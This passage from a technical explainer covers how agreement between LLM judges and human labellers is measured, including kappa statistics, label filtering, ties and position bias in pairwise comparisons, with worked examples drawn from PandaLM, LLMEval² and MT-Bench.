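PandaLM reports far higher agreement. The average kappas for its three labellers are 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each labeller used the three labels about as often as they appear in the final set, a kappa of 0.85 means two labellers agreed on roughly 91% of pairs.

Those figures describe the 999 pairs left after Wang, Yu and colleagues removed about 1,500 others. They took out pairs with strong disagreement to keep each labeller's kappa above 0.85. The kappas therefore show that the filter worked, but they don't measure how well three trained people agree when they compare the answers of small 2023 models without such filtering.

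Three people choosing at random among three labels will all agree on about one pair in nine. A builder who kept only those pairs could report perfect agreement on meaningless labels. PandaLM's labellers were certainly not guessing, and its builders kept two pairs in five. But a high kappa calculated after filtering does not by itself rule out substantial disagreement before it.

There is still a reasonable case for filtering, because unreliable labels make it harder to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. Suppose there are no ties, and one judge is right on 90% of pairs and another on 80%. If 60% of the labels are no better than coin flips, each judge will match half of those on average. Their scores become 66% and 62%, so the gap shrinks from ten points to four, which on a small benchmark can easily be due to chance. Removing the unreliable labels restores the ten-point gap.

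Removing the pairs that people disagree on is likely to make a judge's score too optimistic, because a developer who runs the judge on new answers can't remove such pairs first. The FiRE translation benchmark kept the pairs on which labelers split two to one, and judges did noticeably worse on those than on the unanimous ones.

Filtering also discards pairs regardless of why the labellers disagreed. If the discarded pairs mostly needed extra knowledge, as Wang, Yu and colleagues argued, many of them had a right answer that someone with more time or training could have found. These pairs are useful for testing a judge, since a capable model may be able to draw on knowledge the labellers lacked. Having a specialist settle the disagreements would have kept some of these pairs, but it would have cost more.

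The filter may also have reduced the share of ties. People are most likely to disagree when two answers are nearly equal in quality, which are also the pairs some of them will call ties. Only 11% of the filtered set are ties. In a later part of the study, people compared differently tuned versions of the same five models on 170 of the test prompts and called 38% of those pairs ties. Two versions of the same model were bound to be close in quality, so the filter can't explain the whole difference, but it probably explains some of it.

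### Is disagreement noise or information?

People disagree about filtering because they disagree about what a label is. On one view, each pair has a correct verdict, which may be a tie, and labellers who miss it were hasty or badly informed. Disagreement is then noise, which can be reduced by adding labellers, training them better, taking a vote, or removing the worst pairs.

On the other view, some pairs have no single correct verdict because the prompt and criteria allow more than one, so careful people can disagree without anyone being wrong. This is called rating indeterminacy. The two answers about business etiquette in Japan are a likely example, because the question gives no basis for deciding which answer's extra advice is more useful. Taking a majority vote on such a pair discards the disagreement, which is accurate information about the pair.

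If a pair has a right answer and most people can see it, adding labellers makes the label more reliable. Voting works differently when people have good reasons to prefer either answer. Suppose 60% of all qualified people would prefer the first answer and 40% the second. A panel of three will choose the second answer about 35% of the time, so the reference label depends heavily on who is on the panel, and a judge that disagrees with the label may agree with most people. A much larger panel would nearly always choose the first answer, but the label still wouldn't show that 40% of people prefer the second.

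MT-Bench contains some evidence on how common each kind of disagreement is. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4 and saw its explanation, they called its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases. In 34%, they were willing to change their vote after seeing the argument, which suggests their disagreement was noise. In about 41%, they found GPT-4's verdict reasonable but kept their own, which looks more like indeterminacy. In the other 25%, they thought GPT-4 was wrong.

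This evidence is only suggestive. GPT-4 writes persuasively, so some labellers may have abandoned a good vote, and it is easy to call an opposing view reasonable. A cleaner test would give the same people the same pairs again after a few weeks. Someone who often contradicts their earlier labels is adding noise. If people are consistent with themselves but still disagree with one another, they are probably applying different standards, and collecting more labels won't make them agree.

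The medical study shows how much a judge's score can depend on which of these views is chosen. Its four experts all chose the same label on only 19% of pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. The average kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five datasets. On four of the datasets, at least two experts agreed with each other less often than chance would predict. Each dataset had only about 50 pairs, however, so the individual values are rough. Agreement was highest on summaries of structured, factual answers.

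GPT-4 matched at least one of four experts on 83% of pairs, but their majority label on only about 51%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, use this case to warn that raw agreement depends on the reference standard. They compare agreement rates from 13 studies and find a range of 66% to 96%. Some of that spread may reflect what each study counted as a match, as well as how good the judges were.

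Chen and colleagues lean towards the second view. They regard the experts' differences as a diversity of perspectives, and suggest that GPT-4 has absorbed many such perspectives from its training data. Giving the judge credit for matching any expert makes sense if every expert's label is defensible, but it is a very lenient test when the experts disagree so much. A judge that picked one of the three labels at random would match at least one expert a third of the time when all four experts chose the same label, two thirds of the time when they used two labels between them, and every time when they used all three. Given how often the experts agreed, random verdicts would match at least one of them on between 60% and 76% of pairs. GPT-4's 83% is better than that, but not by a wide margin.

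The majority label was a tie on about 49% of pairs, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have matched it nearly as often as GPT-4 did. GPT-4's agreement with individual experts ranged from 37% to 51%.

Chen and colleagues also examined the 42 pairs on which GPT-4 matched none of the experts. In 23 of them, GPT-4 called a tie while the experts preferred one of the summaries, often because the two were very similar. In seven, it chose a summary that no expert had chosen, often after overlooking a subtle clinical difference. In the other 12, two experts preferred one summary, two preferred the other, and GPT-4 called a tie. An evenly split vote counts as a tie, so GPT-4 still matched the majority label on those 12.

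## What does Cohen's kappa measure that a percentage does not?

In the medical study, GPT-4 matched the experts' majority label only slightly more often than a judge that always answered "tie" would have. Cohen's kappa includes this comparison, but with a percentage, the reader has to work out what a judge could score without reading the answers.

### Why a percentage has no fixed zero

A judge that guesses between two equally common labels will match about 50% of them, and one that guesses among three such labels will match about 33%. A score of 50% is therefore no better than guessing when there are two labels, but much better when there are three.

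Chance agreement can be much higher when one label is more common than the other. Carletta (1996), in *Assessing Agreement on Classification Tasks*, imagined two raters who both use the same one of two labels 95% of the time. If neither looks at the items, both will choose the common label on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of them and the rare label on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. They will agree 90.5% of the time, so a raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

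Carletta wrote for researchers who label conversations. Their studies measured agreement in several ways, none of which allowed for chance, so nobody could compare the figures. Carletta urged them to adopt kappa, which was already common in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. According to *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), kappa quickly became the standard measure in the field. Many people who now test language-model judges come from that field, which is probably why they use kappa too.

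Two raters can also get the same percentage in different ways. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* (Bland, 2015) shows this with an invented example. One rater says yes to 20 of 100 items and no to the other 80. A second rater also says yes to 20, and agrees with the first on 10 yeses and 70 noes. A third rater says no to everything. The second and third raters each agree with the first on 80 items, but the third hasn't paid any attention to the items. Kappa is 0.37 for the second rater and 0 for the third.

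### The formula

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published the formula in 1960:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement (o for "observed") and pₑ is the chance agreement (e for "expected"). The top of the fraction is how much agreement the judge added beyond chance, and the bottom is the most any judge could add, since raw agreement can't exceed 1. Kappa is therefore the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieved.

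To calculate pₑ, we need a model of what two raters would do if their labels had nothing to do with each other. In Cohen's model, each rater keeps their own label shares but assigns the labels independently of the other rater. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the shares of pairs on which the person says "first", "second" and "tie", and let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the judge's shares. The chance that both say "first" on a given pair is a₁ × b₁, as with any two independent events. The same goes for the other labels, and adding them up gives the chance that the two agree on any label:

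pₑ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃

Researchers calculate chance agreement from the labels they have already collected, using the share of each label that each rater gave. It is a baseline that shows how often the judge would have agreed with people if it had picked labels at random in the same proportions. Using it doesn't require assuming that anyone actually guessed.

### A worked example

Suppose a person and a judge both label 100 pairs, with these results:

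| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Judge: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: A | 32 | 5 | 3 | 40 |
| Person: B | 6 | 30 | 4 | 40 |
| Person: tie | 8 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 46 | 42 | 12 | 100 |

The two agree on the pairs along the diagonal, so

pₒ = (32 + 30 + 5) / 100 = 0.67

The totals give the label shares. The person's are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and the judge's are 0.46, 0.42 and 0.12:

pₑ = (0.40 × 0.46) + (0.40 × 0.42) + (0.20 × 0.12) = 0.184 + 0.168 + 0.024 = 0.376

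κ = (0.67 − 0.376) / (1 − 0.376) = 0.294 / 0.624 = 0.47

Chance alone would have produced about 38 matches, which left room for about 62 more. The judge managed 29 of those, or 47%.

Rearranging the formula shows that a judge would get a kappa of 0.47 if it gave the person's label on 47% of pairs and labelled the rest at random, in its usual proportions. The random labels would match 37.6% of the time, so the judge would agree with the person on 0.47 + 0.53 × 0.376 = 0.67 of all pairs. Real judges don't divide pairs so neatly, but the example helps to avoid the common mistake of reading a kappa of 0.47 as 47% of labels being right.

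The formula treats the two raters alike, so swapping the rows and columns of the table leaves kappa at 0.47. Kappa therefore can't show whether a judge declares too few ties or too many, but the table can. The person called 20 pairs ties, and the judge agreed on only five of them. Partly for this reason, *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) recommends publishing the table of counts along with any single score.

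### What 1, 0 and negative values mean

A kappa of 1 means the two raters agree on every pair, which is only possible if both use each label the same number of times. In the worked example, the person called eight more ties than the judge, so they must have disagreed on at least eight pairs. With those label shares, kappa could not have been higher than 0.87.

A kappa of 0 means that raw agreement equals the agreement expected by chance. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0, because its raw agreement and its chance agreement both equal that verdict's share of the reference labels. For example, a judge that always answers "second" has a kappa of 0 on both PandaLM and LLMEval².

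A kappa below 0 means that the raters agree less often than chance would predict. On a small set of pairs, a slightly negative value can easily be due to chance. A strongly negative one suggests that the raters are using the labels in opposite ways, perhaps because a script has mixed up A and B. Kappa reaches its lowest value, −pₑ / (1 − pₑ), when the raters never agree. This minimum is −1 if chance agreement is 0.5, and −0.60 with the label shares in the worked example.

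Kappa is lower than raw agreement unless agreement is perfect. In the example, it is 20 points lower. A reader used to percentages may think 0.47 is a much worse result than 67%, although both describe the same verdicts. Researchers have proposed verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate", but these also have problems.

### When kappa only restates accuracy

On some benchmarks, kappa contains no more information than the percentage. Suppose there are no ties, and the first answer is better in exactly half the pairs. The reference shares are then a₁ = a₂ = ½, and the judge's two shares add up to 1, so

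pₑ = ½b₁ + ½b₂ = ½(b₁ + b₂) = ½

This is true for every judge, even one that picks the first answer 90% of the time. Putting ½ into the formula gives

κ = (pₒ − ½) / ½ = 2pₒ − 1

or, since many papers call raw agreement accuracy, κ = 2 × accuracy − 1. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.50 and 90% becomes 0.80. Kappa puts the judges in exactly the same order as accuracy does.

Rao and Callison-Burch give this identity for the case where both raters split their labels evenly, but it also holds when only one rater does. In their worked example, the human labels split 50/50 and the judge's split 60/40. Accuracy is 0.70 and kappa is 0.40, which fits the identity.

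Benchmark builders often come close to this situation by leaving out ties and shuffling the order of the answers. The identity then makes it easy to convert between kappa and accuracy. If JudgeBench's labels were evenly split and the judges declared no ties, the kappas of 0.309 for GPT-4o and 0.606 for GPT-5.4 would correspond to accuracies of about 65% and 80%.

Converting accuracy to kappa doubles the gap between two judges, which can make a small difference look more impressive. It also doubles the margin of error, so the evidence that one judge is better than the other is equally strong on either scale. With 350 pairs, the size of JudgeBench's main set, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The corresponding kappa of 0.60 has a margin of about 0.08, using Bland's formula for the standard error.

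At the opposite extreme, all the reference labels are the same. This happens with RewardBench if nobody shuffles the answers and the better one always comes first. A judge's raw agreement and chance agreement then both equal how often it picks the first answer, so kappa is 0 for any judge that makes a mistake. For a judge that makes none, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, so kappa is undefined, which is inconvenient but less misleading than a score of 100%.

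### When kappa adds something

Kappa is more useful when a benchmark includes ties, when one label is much more common than the others, or when researchers compare results across benchmarks. The next table shows how much the label shares affect kappa. In each row, the judge has a raw agreement of 70% with the reference labels and uses each label as often as it appears in them.

| Reference labels | First / second / tie | Chance agreement | Kappa at 70% raw agreement |
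|---|---|---|---|
| Even split, no ties | 50% / 50% / 0% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM | 42% / 47% / 11% | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| LLMEval² | 41% / 40% / 19% | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The same percentage agreement is further above chance on LLMEval² than on a benchmark without ties, because allowing ties adds a third label, which makes chance matches less common.

Kappa doesn't adjust for how hard the pairs are, though. In the earlier example of close and lopsided pairs, a larger share of lopsided ones raised a judge's raw agreement from 84% to about 92%. If the labels are evenly split and there are no ties, chance agreement is 0.5 in both cases, so kappa rises from 0.68 to about 0.85 even though the judge is no better. Kappa allows a fairer comparison across benchmarks than percentages do, but a higher kappa can still reflect easier pairs.

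Comparing the judge's kappa with the kappa between humans on the same material avoids this problem. *DeepSurvey* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge of machine-written literature surveys and reported a kappa of 0.65 between the judge and human experts, against 0.70 between the humans. Readers can then see how close the judge comes to human agreement, which is more helpful than knowing only how far it is above chance.

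*Judging the Judges* has some of the best evidence that correcting for chance can change how closely judges appear to agree with people. In this study, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judges mark short answers to trivia questions as correct or incorrect, and compared the marks with a person's. They first used Cohen's kappa, but switched to the closely related Scott's pi because of theoretical objections to kappa. Scott's pi has the same formula but pools the two raters' label shares to calculate chance agreement. In the 100-pair example, the pooled shares are 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16, and pi is 0.469, compared with 0.471 for kappa.

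Nearly all of their judges had high raw agreement. Llama-3 8B, a small open model, had raw agreement well above 80% but a pi of only 0.59. Correcting for chance also changed the order of some judges. Gemma 2B, an even smaller model, had the lowest pi of all, although its raw agreement was higher than that of a simple rule that accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

Thakur and colleagues then compared the overall exam scores that judges and people gave to each model. Some judges with more than 90% raw agreement gave scores more than 10 points away from the human ones. When pi was above 0.80, the difference was at most about five points. At least on this task, the chance-corrected figure was a better guide than raw agreement to whether someone could rely on a judge's scores. It was a poorer guide to rankings, since one small judge with a pi of only 0.66 ranked the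 models almost exactly as people did.

### A judge that never declares a tie

Ties affect kappa in a way that is easy to misread. LLMEval² has 1,050 pairs where the first answer is better, 1,021 where the second is better, and 482 ties. Suppose a judge never declares a tie but is right on every other pair. Its raw agreement is

pₒ = (1,050 + 1,021) / 2,553 = 0.81

It still has to choose an answer on each of the 482 tied pairs. If it chooses the first on half of them and the second on the other half, its label shares are 0.506, 0.494 and 0. Then

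pₑ = (0.411 × 0.506) + (0.400 × 0.494) + (0.189 × 0) = 0.41

and kappa is about 0.68. Choosing the first answer on all 482 pairs gives almost the same result.

Most of the drop from 0.81 to 0.68 comes from the ordinary correction for chance, not from the judge ignoring ties. A judge that made the same number of mistakes but used all three labels as often as they appear in the reference labels would have a kappa of about 0.70. Never using the tie label therefore lowers the first judge's kappa by only about 0.02. Its 482 wrong verdicts lower kappa more, and they lower raw agreement too.

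A simple formula gives the highest kappa that such a judge can reach. Let t be the share of ties, and suppose the remaining labels split evenly between the two answers. The judge's raw agreement is at most 1 − t. Its chance agreement is (1 − t)/2, however it chooses on the tied pairs. Kappa then comes to

κ = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

The limit falls quickly as ties become more common:

| Labels | Ties | Highest raw agreement without declaring ties | Highest kappa |
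|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 11% | 89% | 0.81 |
| FiRE, overall quality (English to Chinese) | 16% | 84% | 0.72 |
| LLMEval² | 19% | 81% | 0.68 |
| Medical summaries | 49% | 51% | 0.34 |
| FiRE, consistency of style (English to Chinese) | 70% | 30% | 0.18 |

These limits are approximate because the other labels don't split exactly evenly. They also depend on the researchers counting the ties. Some researchers drop tied pairs before calculating kappa, and others use a weighted kappa that treats a tie as a partial match.

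Published results show that this kind of judge exists. When a paper gives both raw agreement and kappa, a reader can recover the chance agreement by rearranging the formula:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ)

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on LLMEval² using Wang and colleagues' method, which combines scores from several runs with the answers in both orders. They reported a raw agreement of 0.5735 and a kappa of 0.2807, so chance agreement was 0.407. Given LLMEval²'s label counts, chance agreement can be that high only if the judge called at most about 2% of pairs ties, while people called 19% ties. The judge probably declared so few because two combined scores are rarely exactly equal.

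In their PandaLM results, avoiding ties seems to lower kappa only slightly. Two versions of their own judge had the same raw agreement, 74.5%, but kappa was 0.537 for the version that averaged its scores and 0.550 for the version that took a vote. The implied chance agreement is 0.449 for the averaging version, which is about what a judge that never declared a tie would have. It is 0.432 for the voting version, which suggests that this version declared more ties. Since raw agreement was the same, the 0.013 difference in kappa comes entirely from how often the two versions used each label.

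The same calculation helps when a paper presents accuracy and kappa as separate signs of progress. On LLMEval², the best version of the new judge raised raw agreement by three percentage points and kappa by 0.063. About 0.05 of the kappa increase follows directly from the higher raw agreement, and only the remaining 0.01 or so reflects a change in the label shares.

### More than two raters

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, which is enough for a judge and a set of reference labels. But benchmark builders often have three or more people label each pair, and they need a figure for how well the whole group agrees. They can calculate kappa for every two labellers and average the results, but Artstein and Poesio think a statistic designed for several raters is better.

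The statistician Joseph Fleiss published the best-known version of kappa for more than two raters, Fleiss' kappa, in 1971. Its calculation starts with the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, as in the FairEval estimate, so a two-to-one split among three raters counts as ⅓. The average of these shares over all items is the observed agreement.

For chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels, squares each label's share and adds the squares. Suppose three people label 100 pairs. They are unanimous on 50, split two to one on 40, and all differ on 10. Of their 300 labels, 40% are "first", 40% are "second" and 20% are "tie". Then

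observed agreement = (50 × 1 + 40 × ⅓ + 10 × 0) / 100 = 0.633

chance agreement = 0.40² + 0.40² + 0.20² = 0.36

Fleiss' kappa = (0.633 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.43

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it pools the raters' label shares. Artstein and Poesio blame the name for much later confusion, since many papers that report "kappa" for several raters use Fleiss' version. The two formulas usually give similar results on judge benchmarks, but anyone reproducing a published figure needs to know which one the researchers used.

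The method also limits how high kappa can be for the three FairEval labellers, any two of whom agreed on between 43% and 58% of pairs on average. With three labels, the pooled chance agreement is at least one third, which it reaches when all the labels are equally common. Fleiss' kappa for the FairEval labellers is therefore at most 0.15 if average agreement was 43%, and at most 0.36 if it was 58%.

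Krippendorff's alpha, named after Klaus Krippendorff, who worked on content analysis, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

If every disagreement counts equally, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. In the example with 300 labels, Fleiss' kappa is 0.427 and alpha is 0.429.

Alpha is more useful when some labels are missing, as in a benchmark like MT-Bench, where some pairs have several votes and many have only one. Pairs with a single vote drop out of the calculation because there is no second vote to compare. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. A researcher might decide that "first" against "second" is a full disagreement and "first" against "tie" is half of one. The value of alpha then depends partly on that decision, so the paper has to explain it.

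Neither statistic tests a judge well if the researcher simply adds the judge to the group of human raters. Three people and one judge make six pairs of raters, and only three of those pairs include the judge, so close agreement among the people can hide a poor judge. The researcher still has to compare the judge with the people separately.

### Why kappa is not a correlation

Kappa measures agreement, not correlation, although Zhang and colleagues call their statistic the "kappa correlation coefficient". A correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If a judge scores every answer two points higher than a person does, their scores have a perfect correlation of 1, even though they never give the same score. Kappa calculated with each score as a separate label would be 0 or lower.

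A correlation also needs numbers, or at least labels with a natural order. To correlate verdicts on pairs, a researcher might code "first" as 1, "tie" as 0 and "second" as −1, which assumes that a tie is halfway between the other two. Cohen's kappa doesn't need that assumption, because it only uses whether two labels are the same.

When there are only two labels, kappa and correlation are much closer. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the three most common correlation coefficients, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's, all give the same number in this case, called phi, so a paper that reports all three is repeating one result. Kappa equals phi when both raters use each label at the same rate, and is closer to zero when they don't.

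Kappa and phi can differ when a judge has a strong position bias. Suppose people prefer the first answer in 50 of 100 pairs and the second in the rest, while the judge picks the first answer 90 times. The judge agrees with people on all 50 pairs where they prefer the first answer, but on only 10 of the 50 where they prefer the second. Its accuracy is 60%, so its kappa is 0.20, while phi is 0.33. Phi is higher because it doesn't penalize the judge's overuse of "first" in the same way. A large gap between kappa and phi is therefore a sign that the judge and the people use the labels in different proportions, although the label shares show this more directly.

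## How do answer order and ties change the score?

A judge's kappa depends partly on whether researchers show each pair of answers in one order or both, what they do when the verdict changes with the order, and whether they count ties. Together, these choices can change the same judge's kappa by more than 0.2.

### Measuring the effect of order

Wang and colleagues gave the name "conflict rate" to the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. For N pairs, let vᵢ be the verdict on pair i in the original order and wᵢ the verdict after the swap. Both record which answer won, wherever it appeared, or a tie. Then

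conflict rate = (number of pairs where vᵢ ≠ wᵢ) / N

A judge that says "first" both times has picked two different answers, so that counts as a conflict.

The full results of the 2023 swap experiment also show which way each judge leaned:

| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 41 | 19 | 37 of 80 |
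| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 74 | 74 | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2 | 66 | 66 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 30 | 72 | 42 of 80 |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 questions when Vicuna's answers came second, but on only two when the same answers came first.

When the ChatGPT judge compared Vicuna with Alpaca, all 42 conflicts favored the answer in second place, since moving Vicuna there gained it 42 wins. GPT-4 favored first place, but less uniformly. Moving Vicuna to first place against ChatGPT gained it a net 22 wins from 37 conflicts. The other 15 conflicts cancelled each other out or were changes between a tie and a win for ChatGPT.

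The conflict rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. ChatGPT's rate of 82.5% came from a prompt that asked for two scores and then an explanation. The rate fell to 50% when the researchers asked it to name the better answer instead, and to 35% when they kept the scores but asked for the explanation first and combined three runs. Zheng and colleagues found that Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave the same verdict in both orders on only 23.8% of very similar pairs, but on 56.2% after they renamed the two assistants in the prompt, so some of its apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

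Papers also differ in what they count as a conflict. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts any change of verdict, as Wang and colleagues do. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) counts only pairs on which the judge picks the same position in both orders. A win in one order and a tie in the other is a conflict under the first definition but not the second, so the second gives a lower rate for any judge that sometimes gives such verdicts.

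A judge can also change its verdict by chance rather than because of answer order. Repeating a comparison in the same order helps separate the two causes. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in both orders, then repeated the procedure twice on 500 of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gave the same combined verdict from the two orders all three times on every repeated pair. Its verdicts in the two orders conflicted on about 14% of the 4,000 pairs, so chance can explain very few of those conflicts.

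### Why close pairs conflict more

Suppose a judge scores answers out of ten and adds half a point to whichever comes first. An answer that is two points better will win in either position, but one that is only 0.3 points better will win when it comes first and lose when it comes second. The bias changes the verdict only when it is larger than the gap in quality. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-4's scores. Order often changed the verdict when the two scores were within a point of each other, and seldom when they were three or more points apart.

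Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain the pattern with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Each text has a strength θ, and the probability that text i beats text j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If the strengths are equal, each text has a 50% chance of winning, and two independent verdicts differ half the time even without position bias. If the gap is 3, the stronger text wins about 95% of the time and two verdicts differ 9% of the time. Modeling position bias as a bonus of 1 for the first text raises the expected conflict rate to 61% for equal texts and 13% for texts with a gap of 3.

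Brocai and Becker tested six judges on texts that people had already rated, so they could measure the gap between two texts independently of the judge. One set contained 200 school reading passages that teachers had compared for ease of understanding. When the order of the two texts was swapped, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict on 66% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 96% in the quarter with the largest. For Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, the figures were 9% and 46%.

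MT-Bench fits the same pattern. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 67.5% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, which were similar in quality, and on 98.8% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Consistency was also higher on maths and coding (86%) than on the humanities (36%), where two answers can both be good in different ways. Zheng and colleagues point out that the judges' confidence on maths was often misplaced, so consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

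### Turning two verdicts into one

Researchers must combine a judge's outputs from both orders into a single verdict to compare with the reference label. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores. If answer A scores 8 to B's 7 when A comes first, and 7 to B's 9 when A comes second, A averages 7.5 and B averages 8, so B wins. Averaging uses the size of each preference as well as its direction. It also produces very few ties, as the LLMEval² results showed.

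Zheng and colleagues instead declared a winner only if the judge preferred the same answer in both orders, and called every conflict a tie. The pair in the example would be a tie under this rule. A judge that is more sensitive to order produces more ties. ChatGPT's 66 conflicts would have made at least 66 of the 80 pairs ties.

Another option, which takes fewer judge calls, is to show each pair once, in a random order. The only ties are then those the judge gives as its verdict. Zheng and colleagues warn that this approach needs many pairs. With only 80 pairs, the result depends noticeably on the shuffle, so Wang and colleagues averaged results over 100 random shuffles whenever they tested a method that used one order.

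The effect on kappa depends on how people labelled the conflicted pairs. When people preferred one answer, using a random order gives the judge a 50% chance of matching them, while counting the conflict as a tie gives it no chance. When people called the pair a tie, counting the conflict as a tie always matches them, and a random order never does if the judge named a winner in both orders. Counting conflicts as ties therefore gives higher raw agreement when people called more than a third of the conflicted pairs ties.

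A hypothetical judge shows how large the difference can be. It never declares a tie, and on each benchmark its verdict changes with answer order on 20 of 100 pairs. The first benchmark has no ties, and the judge is right on 68 of the 80 consistent pairs. On the second, people call 20 pairs ties, including 12 of the inconsistent pairs, and the judge is right on 61 of the 80 consistent pairs. Suppose that averaging its scores over both orders picks the preferred answer on three quarters of the inconsistent pairs where people have a preference.

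| How the researcher combines the orders | Judge's ties | Kappa, no human ties | Kappa, 20% human ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the scores | 0% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Call a conflict a tie | 20% | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Use one random order | 0% | 0.56 | 0.42 |

Averaging gives the highest kappa on the first benchmark, and the tie rule gives the highest on the second. A researcher who tried all three and reported only the best would make the judge look better than it is.

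Brocai and Becker suggest that when a judge changes its verdict on a very close pair, the texts are too close to separate, which is a reasonable argument for calling conflicts ties. The argument is weaker for a judge like Gemma-3-4B, which also changed its verdict on more than half of the farthest pairs. Most of those ties reflect the judge's bias and have little to do with how similar the texts are.

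In the extreme case, a judge always picks the first answer. Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) note in *LLM Comparative Assessment* that combining the two orders then makes all answers look equally good. They proposed using the probability that the model assigns to each choice. Suppose the model gives the first answer a 90% chance of being better when answer A is first, and a 70% chance when answer B is first. It picks the first answer both times, but if the researcher requires 80% before accepting that choice, A wins in both orders. Liusie and colleagues set this threshold so that each position wins half the time. For the open model FlanT5-11B, this raised the share of correct verdicts on the coherence of summaries from 61.6% to 66.2%. The method only works if the researcher can see the probabilities or estimate them by running the judge many times.

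Correcting for order doesn't always make a judge agree more with people. Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, tested the tie rule with five judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Agreement with people rose by 4.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This was the only clear gain from swapping alone, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a similar result for the order of score options in a rubric. Balancing that order detectably improved agreement with people in eight of 12 tests, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias.

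### MT-Bench's two figures

Many papers cite MT-Bench for the finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time. That figure leaves out ties. Zheng and colleagues counted agreement in two ways, and the results for the first turn of the conversation were quite different:

| | Ties kept, conflicts counted as ties | Only votes where neither side has a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement from random guessing | 33% | 50% |
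| GPT-4 and people | 66% (1,343 votes) | 85% (859 votes) |
| Two people | 63% (721 votes) | 81% (479 votes) |

The well-known 85% comes from the second column, which drops 484 of the 1,343 votes (36%). GPT-4 agreed with people on about 886 of all the votes (66%) and on about 730 of the 859 without ties (85%). The difference is about 156, so GPT-4 and the labeller both had a tie on roughly a third of the dropped votes. On the rest, one had a tie and the other picked a winner.

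GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other, whichever rule was used for ties. But the 85% figure covers only pairs on which GPT-4 and the labeller both chose a winner. A developer can't use it to predict how often GPT-4 will match a person on new pairs, because nobody knows in advance which pairs will be ties.

Leaving out ties can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues tested three judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Without ties, agreement with the voters was 87% for GPT-4, 84% for Claude and 83% for GPT-3.5. With ties, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. The weaker judges gave conflicting verdicts more often, and leaving out ties drops every conflict. This kept 63% of the votes when GPT-4 was the judge but only 48% when Claude was. A judge can therefore score well without ties even if it is consistent only on the easy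 pairs.

### One table, several kappas

The 100-pair table from the explanation of kappa, where raw agreement was 0.67 and kappa 0.47, makes it possible to see the effect of each rule on the same verdicts. The person, the judge or both called a tie on 27 pairs. Dropping these leaves 73:

| | Judge: A | Judge: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: A | 32 | 5 | 37 |
| Person: B | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 38 | 35 | 73 |

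pₒ = (32 + 30) / 73 = 0.85

pₑ = (37/73 × 38/73) + (36/73 × 35/73) = 0.50

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Dropping the 27 pairs raises kappa from 0.47 to 0.70, although no verdict changes. Chance agreement rises from 0.376 to 0.50, which on its own would lower kappa, but raw agreement rises by more because the two raters had agreed on only five of the dropped pairs.

Researchers can also drop only the pairs that the person called ties. This leaves 80 pairs, and the judge's ties on seven of them count as disagreements. Raw agreement is then 0.78 and kappa is 0.59. Han and Kim used this method and counted the judge's conflicts as ties, so those were disagreements too. Flash-Lite had ties on 14.9% of pairs and a kappa of 0.302. If the human votes were split about evenly between left and right, dropping Flash-Lite's ties as well would raise its kappa to about 0.41.

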